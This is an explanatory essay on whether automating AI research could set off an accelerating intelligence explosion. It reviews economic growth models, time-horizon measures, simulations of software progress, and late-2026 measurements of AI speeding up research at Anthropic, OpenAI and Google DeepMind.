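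Ideas also get harder to find, so Tadepalli works out what it takes for progress to keep accelerating. Each time a lab doubles its cumulative research effort, the supply of AI labour and the ceiling must both more than double. The first condition is the familiar one that r exceeds one, applied to the efficiency of running AI. For the second, with an elasticity of 0.61, the ceiling doubles whenever the human share of the work falls by about 24%, for example from 10% to 7.6%. If both conditions hold, progress keeps accelerating even though people always have some of the work left to do.

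### From time horizons to automated work

It is hard to check the capability condition, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but it released only overall shares. Tadepalli therefore uses time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The method has four steps:

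1. Treat length as difficulty. An AI with a four-hour horizon can do every task that takes a person up to four hours, and none that takes longer.
2. Count hours, not tasks. The automated share is the share of all research hours that people would spend on tasks within the horizon.
3. Estimate how those hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli takes 96 tasks that METR had skilled people complete against the clock, and fits a curve to the ones longer than four hours. On this curve, each time the length doubles, the share of hours in still longer tasks falls by 60%.
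4. Combine the two. Each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work.

For instance, if people still did half the research, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three.

METR found that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to bigger training runs, which would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips. Based on these figures, software progress has doubled the horizon about once for every doubling of research effort. Each doubling of effort would therefore remove about 60% of the remaining human work, well above the required 24%. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, since the central estimate of its return is only 1.07.

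### Are longer tasks harder?

The 60% figure depends on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. Research projects can last months, so the curve has to hold far beyond the data. If Tadepalli instead fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. That would still be enough with an elasticity of 0.61. But if research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the human share has to halve with each doubling of effort, so 30% is too little.

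Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Correcting thousands of similar errors takes a person a long time but isn't especially hard, while choosing the next experiment may take only a few minutes but require years of experience. Length is still somewhat useful because a longer task usually gives an AI more chances to make a fatal mistake. If the chance of failure is the same for every hour of human work, the chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer. This explains why AI fails at long tasks made up of steps it can do, but not why it might fail at a short task that needs good judgement.

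The tasks also aren't a representative sample of AI research. METR chose them for a test suite that covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, so the spread of task lengths partly reflects METR's choices. The tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. METR rates them on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals. The average task has about three, and none has more than eight.

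Tadepalli compares the result with two other sets of tasks. The equivalent figure is 73% for 246 coding jobs from open-source projects, but the developers were asked to choose jobs of no more than two hours, which leaves out most long ones. For 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, the figure is about 60% again, but those tasks have little to do with AI research, and the people who wrote them estimated the times themselves.

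These comparisons make the curve more plausible, but they don't show that AI will progress along it. If 5% of research hours go to judgements that don't get easier as time horizons grow, the human share will never fall below 5%. Total effort would then peak at 20 times the human level if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, or 400 times if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Either increase could produce a dramatic burst of progress, but that progress wouldn't keep accelerating.

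Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would show only that an AI could do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability. The AI might still lack creativity, or the ability to learn from a few examples and keep learning on the job.

### Can numbers replace talent?

Tadepalli developed the task model partly to avoid an odd implication of the Jones equation. The equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. It therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Dividing research into tasks makes this less of a problem, because no number of AI copies can do a task that AI can't do at all.

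Within each task, however, the model still treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply, so an AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which other forecasters consider important.

Whether many mediocre attempts can replace talent depends on the problem. A million of them may work very well if a computer can check the answers, since only one has to succeed. But when recognising a good idea takes as much talent as having one, extra attempts mostly add work for the few who can judge them.

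Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about as much as 16–35% more AI researchers. They derive this from a 2023 study of how far extra inference compute can make up for less training. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the estimate held over that whole gap, between 11 and 120 copies of the older model could replace one copy of the newer one. That might be true for simple, checkable tasks, but it is hard to believe for difficult research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and models.

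This is why Ord uses the term "labour explosion" for the outcome of models in which only efficiency improves. A company could end up with billions of AI researchers that are no more intelligent than the first thousand. A forecast of how cheap AI labour will become is therefore not enough to tell whether AI will leave human intelligence far behind, as Good predicted.

Even unlimited computing power might not make AI good at everything. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose results a computer can verify. Performance may plateau on tasks whose results can't be scored reliably.

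### An acceleration in some abilities

Some AI research tasks have results that are easy to check, while others are more open-ended. A lab can test a faster chip program in seconds but may need months of experiments to judge a research direction. If AI remains much weaker at open-ended work, the gap could slow the feedback loop.

But the feedback loop might depend mainly on work whose results can be checked. Cunningham and colleagues model a narrow acceleration in which only the abilities that help improve algorithms feed back into AI research, so the broad abilities that matter to the economy can lag without slowing the loop.

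For broad abilities to accelerate too, they must keep responding to better algorithms. Suppose the feedback loops have a total strength of 1.3. This is above the threshold of one, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If every 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency also makes broad abilities 0.5% less responsive to further gains, we subtract 0.5 and get 0.8, which is below the threshold. Broad abilities would improve more and more slowly, even while progress in algorithms sped up.

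In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review a range of economic models and conclude that automating research may not transform economic growth on its own, but that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically.

Society might change slowly even if progress in AI's broad abilities accelerated. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit social transformation more than the speed of AI progress does. They say many AI chief executives instead believe superintelligence would remove such bottlenecks.

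A narrow acceleration could still broaden. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning during use. Such algorithms could quickly improve AI in fields where training data is scarce.

### Growth spurts

An acceleration could also be brief. In the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, AI speeds up only part of the work of building a model. Suppose training has two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the compute for the second step reduces the total from 100 to 75, which makes training 33% more efficient. The next halving raises efficiency by another 20%, and the one after that by 11%. Even if the second step needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient as it was at the start.

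A spurt can also end because one part of the system has little room to improve. If a chip program already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run efficiently, and less with new model designs. To keep a spurt going, AI would have to start improving whatever had become the bottleneck.

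Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe another way for progress to come in bursts. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but slowly, while an AI agent is a fast robot that can reach only the lower branches.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and a robot can reach only 60 of them. Working alone, it quickly picks those 60. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, the robot picks the 30 that remain on the lower branches and leaves 20 at the top. A second identical robot would then have nothing to pick, but a second team of people would still be useful. Two AI agents therefore won't be worth as much as two people, even though one agent may be worth as much as one person.

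The robot's work makes progress jump once, but when people resume, they pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per day as before. In the Jones equation, extra AI labour instead raises the rate of progress for as long as it is available.

Cunningham and Shetty find some support for this picture in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One of the best human ideas, a training method called Muon, cut it by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved only about 1% each. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by 11%, but Karpathy didn't consider them groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents at the time could add the equivalent of a week to a month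 of professional work to a well-optimised program before they got stuck. Companies have released stronger models since, so that limit has probably risen.

An explosion depends on how much each generation of AI improves the next. Suppose a robot picks all the apples in a new ten-centimetre layer, and the apples, like the results of AI research, make its successor taller. If the successor is 12 centimetres taller, it can clear a thicker layer, and the gains keep growing. If it is only eight centimetres taller, the gains shrink. In terms of time horizons, Cunningham and Shetty say that each doubling has to lead to improvements that more than double the horizon of the next generation.

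So in this model, an explosion could start while many improvements were still well beyond AI's ability, provided enough others were only just beyond it. Tadepalli objects that the model treats AI labour as abundant, which leaves out the efficiency condition. The model's prediction also depends on how the remaining improvements are distributed by difficulty, which nobody knows. AI might find easy improvements for several generations, each arriving faster than the last, and then reach a point where further progress required another idea as good as Muon.

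## How fast could it go, and where would it stop?

Even if we knew that AI progress would accelerate, we would know little about how fast it would get or how far it would go. In Solomonoff's 1985 example, each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next, so an endless series of doublings fits into four years. This requires that the wait between doublings can shrink without limit and that computer speed can always double again. Neither condition can hold forever, and the speed and size of an explosion depend on when each one fails.

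### Improvement comes in steps

In the equations for r, every improvement takes effect at once. In practice, someone has to find the improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time".

A microphone too close to its own speaker howls because of a similar loop. Sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before it can be amplified again, so if they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. That delay hardly matters, but a step in AI research can take months.

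The runaway lab described earlier, with an r of 2, would reach infinite efficiency after about 41 months if improvements took effect at once. Suppose that it instead works in three-month steps, and that its pace changes only at the start of each step:

| Months since automation | Efficiency with smooth improvement | Efficiency in three-month steps |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.8 times | 4.2 times |
| 36 | 68 times | 15 times |
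| 39 | 430 times | 24 times |
| 42 | (already infinite) | 40 times |
| 60 | (already infinite) | 380,000 times |

With three-month steps, efficiency never reaches infinity, however quickly the gains per step grow, because only a finite number of steps fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Growth can still be extremely fast, as the last row shows.

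### Ord's theorem

To reach infinity by a finite date, AI would have to go round the loop infinitely many times before then. Solomonoff's waits shrink fast enough for this, since each is half as long as the one before. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the waits can shrink more slowly and still have a finite total. If the second generation of computers is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times, and so on, the waits add up to about 1.64 times the first one. But if the speeds are 2, 3 and 4 times the first, and so on, the total wait grows without limit, even though each wait is shorter than the last.

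Ord generalises this into a theorem. Let T_n be the length of the nth trip round the loop, and ΔA_n the amount that it adds to capability, A. Then:

A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

The lengths of all the trips must add up to a finite time, and the total gain must grow without limit. Huge gains can't compensate for trips that shorten too slowly. The gains can get smaller from one trip to the next, as long as their total has no limit.

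Ord gives a pair of examples, which are easier to compare if A starts at 1 and the first trip takes a year:

- **Passes.** The nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A.
- **Fails.** The nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A.

The example that fails grows much faster at first. After 25 months and four trips, its A has 620 digits, while A in the example that passes is about 3. The passing example takes around 50 years to reach 70 and about a century to reach infinity. So we can learn very little about the first few decades of growth from whether it is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date.

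### Fast growth without infinity

In the simple equation with a constant r above one, progress always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that when improvement comes in steps, growth is normally very fast without reaching infinity in finite time, because generation times probably can't get arbitrarily close to zero.

Some loops already take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the instructions and tools that surround a model. But this changes only a small part of what makes the AI a good researcher, so the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Improving how developers train a model takes months, and inventing a new way to make chips can take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these loops, but each probably has a minimum length.

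Ord thinks an explosion might therefore go through phases. For example, if each trip round the loop improves AI by 20%, and automation gradually shortens the trip from a year to a month, growth accelerates from 20% a year to almost ninefold a year. If a month is the shortest possible trip, growth then stays at that rate. Finally, it slows as AI approaches some ceiling.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the length of the loop limits the speed of an explosion. Burtsev borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology. If an improvement in AI's research ability leads, one cycle later, to a further improvement 1.1 times as large, after accounting for problems getting harder, the number is 1.1. Above 1, improvements build on themselves. But if cycles have a fixed length, the extra progress from an improvement can't multiply by more than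 this number each cycle, however much research the lab does. With six-month cycles and a reproduction number of 2, that progress can double every six months at most. With a reproduction number of 1.1, doubling takes at least 3.6 years.

Burtsev's simulations use a six-month cycle and measure the time from broadly competent AI to far more capable AI. That time is 72 years with no feedback, 53 years with feedback too weak to pass the threshold, 12 years with modest feedback above the threshold, and less than six months with very strong feedback. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the possibilities, since nobody has measured the real strength of the feedback.

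### Waiting for training runs

Training is probably the most important delay. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much such delays would slow an explosion.

Developers could reduce the delays from full training runs by improving the same model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch, or by making training more efficient so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either method can go. Repeated post-training could plausibly sustain the early part of an explosion, but developers would still have to wait for a full training run to fix any weakness that post-training can't.

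The need to retrain models also slows the acceleration. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated a software intelligence explosion in 2025, and one version of their model includes retraining. Each time the pace of progress doubles, the lab has to halve the length of its training runs, which uses up one doubling of efficiency. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of efficiency, with retraining it doubles after every six.

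This makes little difference to Davidson and Houlden's results. It slows acceleration, but it also slows any later deceleration, because the lab can let its training runs get longer again. However, the calculation assumes that training can always get shorter. If the pace rose eightfold after the initial boost from automation, a three-month run would have to finish in about 11 days. That may be possible, but training can't keep getting shorter indefinitely.

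### Work that more researchers can't speed up

More chips can't always shorten a training run, because many of its calculations have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of experiments. A lab with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments side by side, but each experiment may take just as long unless the chips are also faster.

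Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues that research labour has a similar limit. The standard equation allows for duplicated work but still implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

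Larger teams are also harder to coordinate. Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, holds that the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a thousand form almost 500,000. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends this rule to teams of people and AI. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once.

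In Trammell's model, a lab's effective research effort equals the research inputs it has or the amount it can usefully divide up and coordinate, whichever is smaller. A lab with a million AI researchers that can coordinate only 10,000 of them progresses as if it had 10,000. Better tools, such as software for managing teams of AI agents, can raise this limit.

What matters is how quickly it rises. At the runaway lab, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, while ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs 41% more useful researchers. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

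- **The limit at least doubles each time.** Coordination never holds the lab back, and each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before.
- **The limit rises by more than 41% but doesn't double.** Progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If the limit rises by 70%, for example, each doubling takes 83% as long as the one before.
- **The limit rises by exactly 41%.** Efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate, which may still be much faster than before automation.

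If the limit rose more slowly than that, progress would slow down. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how fast it rises. Historical values of r don't settle this, because a shortage of researchers was probably the tighter constraint in the past. One possible experiment is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and see when extra agents stop helping.

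Trammell still expects that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. The limit applies to adding researchers, but AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent or better at choosing which experiments to run.

### How high is the ceiling?

An explosion could also end because AI runs out of improvements, and Ord points out several possible ceilings. The best possible neural network might be far less capable than the best possible AI of any kind, and the best silicon chip might be far below what physics allows. Training data might lack information about some subjects. An explosion could even stall because of a weakness in the AI that started it. So even if vastly greater intelligence is physically possible, an explosion might not reach it.

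This kind of ceiling might also rise. Burtsev suggests that AI could exhaust the improvements within one approach, slow down, and then accelerate again after a breakthrough opened up a new approach.

Davidson and Houlden estimated how far AI software could improve by comparing AI with human learning. They assumed that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10^28 calculations. By one estimate, a human brain does about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. AI would therefore have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. Since both numbers are very uncertain, they used a range of 100 to 1 million times.

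They then listed ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a human brain:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the learning on relevant subjects | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
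| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the clearest basis. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, but by Davidson and Houlden's count it takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. Under one rule for training language models efficiently, there should be about 20 pieces of data for each connection. If the same rule applied to brains, which it may not, a brain would learn far more efficiently with fewer connections and more data.

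Multiplying the low estimates together gives about 4 factors of ten, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Because the effective compute used to train AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

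Commenters found the range too narrow. One asked why better learning material might bring a 300-fold gain but not a 3,000-fold or three-million-fold one, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Another pointed out that the cost of transistors fell about 100-million-fold between 1969 and 2005, so gains on this scale do happen. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, but agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's range.

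One reason to doubt the high end, according to Davidson and Houlden, is that researchers have never measured a gain in training efficiency much larger than a hundredfold. But those measurements track how much less compute developers need to reproduce an old level of ability. The ceiling depends on how much more ability they can get from the same compute, and there may be more room for that.

### Simulating the whole explosion

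Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed. The model needs four numbers, which it draws at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
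| Years of progress before the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace when AI labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mostly from expert guesses. Five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Since software accounts for about half of progress, Davidson and Houlden converted this to a tenfold speed-up in software. Asking about each source of improvement separately gave 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. They chose 8 as their middle value, lower than all three estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

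Their value for r also depends heavily on judgement. They start with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They raise it to about 4 because better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper to run, and because that estimate leaves out post-training. They then lower it to 1.7 because the stock of chips would stop growing, and to 1.2 because further progress before automation would use up some of the best ideas. These adjustments are larger than the difference between an r that produces an explosion and one that doesn't.

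During the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress begins to slow. Even if r starts at 2.5, the pace of progress at first doubles only about once for every five or six doublings of software, because extra AI labour has a fairly weak effect.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The table gives the chance of each outcome:

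| Outcome | Main model | With retraining | With a gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

For scale, the first version of ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. The gradual start leads to larger explosions mainly because it begins earlier, and Davidson and Houlden assume that r is higher and the ceiling further away at that point.

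These are chances of fast progress, which doesn't always require acceleration. To make three years of overall progress in one year with no new chips, software must improve six times as fast as it does now. An initial speed-up of at least sixfold is enough if the pace then stays the same. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, the chance of such a speed-up is 60%, almost the same as their 57% result. So someone who trusts the guesses about the initial speed-up can expect three years of progress in one without being confident that r is above one.

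Ten years of progress in four months has a 12% chance in the main model. It requires software to improve 60 times as fast as it does now, almost twice the largest initial speed-up in the model, so the runs that reach this pace have to accelerate a lot after automation. Thirty years of progress in one year is impossible in the main model, but only because its ceiling is never more than 16 years of progress away.

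After criticism of the ceiling on how much software could gain over human learning, Davidson raised it from 10 orders of magnitude to 16 and reran the simulation. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

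## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and by how much?

Davidson and Houlden had to guess how much an AI workforce would speed up research. By late 2026, there were measurements to compare with such guesses. The best measurement, from METR, suggests that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that help from AI is probably the main reason. This figure is uncertain, covers one company and depends partly on evidence that isn't public. Some other figures are much larger, including an eightfold rise in code and a twelvefold gain for researchers, but they don't measure overall progress.

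### Faster tasks, more code and faster progress

AI can speed up a task a great deal while speeding up research as a whole much less. If coding takes half of a researcher's week, making it instant can at most double the pace of research. The gain is smaller still if experiments have to wait for chips.

The amount of code written is an even less reliable measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher whose modelling some colleagues dispute, notes that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the amount of code only so far. If coding used to take half of everyone's time, sensible researchers would write at most twice as much code as before. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers now use code in place of other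 work, or that much of the new code is less valuable. AI may write longer programs for the same job, and people may ask it for small conveniences that weren't worth programming before.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them can also give wrong answers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

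Those developers used the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown itself is now history. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, which have risen quickly since:

- In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
- Anthropic's researchers reported a gain of about four times in April 2026, when the company announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, though they consider the upward trend clear.
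- By November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from internal models, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

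Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. This is one of three indicators in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude, its AI model, then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

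In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, and fully autonomous in none. Chan and colleagues put the share Claude led at 1% in March, while IT之家 puts it at less than 1% in February. Either figure implies a large increase, although an AI model did the grading and the company was assessing itself.

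We couldn't calculate how much AI speeds up research from the 26% figure alone, even if it were accurate. If 26% were a share of working time, and AI did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do about 35% more work. The gain could be larger if AI also sped up the other 74%, or close to zero if people spent the time they saved checking AI's work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

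METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

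The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

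When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Only the first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic.

The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. That view is much harder to argue for when unreleased models are included.

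METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. Scores have sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found an acceleration in 2024 that roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. One of the four measures Epoch AI checked for that period, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

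Some of the 80% may also come from extra chips rather than AI. Training compute is separate from experimental compute, and a lab whose researchers have more ideas will want to test more of them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of an online post, argues that if labour accounts for 55% of research progress and compute for 45%, and a lab expands both equally, AI would account for only 44 of METR's 80 percentage points and extra compute for the other 36. That assumes the lab can keep getting more compute at the same price, which is doubtful when chips are scarce. But the distinction matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which a lab couldn't keep adding compute to run more experiments.

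Outsiders can't settle this question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that the removed information could have helped other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. The removed evidence includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so the public has to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

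The other big limitation is that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks with clear answers. A separate METR study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed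 much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. In an amended S-1 filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

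### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about its agents' performance on tasks than about overall research progress. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

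Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents handle well, which would raise the rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the rise understates the improvement.

In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its figures for code, experiments and agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set priorities, judged results and decided which systems to scale up.

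Google DeepMind is the clearest example of more automation without faster progress. The company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, yet it found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

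In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. But he gave no measurement to support the remark, so it's weaker evidence than the index.

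The companies may be progressing at different rates, or their indexes may measure different things. Either way, a doubling at Anthropic doesn't mean the whole field has doubled its pace.

### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in three steps:

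1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes half. If the contribution from compute doesn't change, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and AI adds only labour, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms. That makes it four to nine times.
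3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. After several months, the necessary gain might be about ten times.

A tenfold gain here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done each day, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, who would duplicate one another's work. Cotra notes that the result is close to the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. The agreement doesn't prove much, because self-reports have been badly wrong before and each step of the estimate uses a rough assumption. For example, the gain in labour could be smaller if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more experimental compute.

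### Is the feedback strong enough?

None of these figures shows that the acceleration can sustain itself. In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether it can by putting numbers into their condition, which requires the product of three terms to exceed one.

If efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, the return to research is about one. Based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 1% gain in efficiency should add about 0.065 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

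One estimate compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. It assumes that researchers got no clear gain from the older model and the reported fourfold gain from the newer one. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain compounds at about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). At 15% per point, the total gain would have been more than ninefold.

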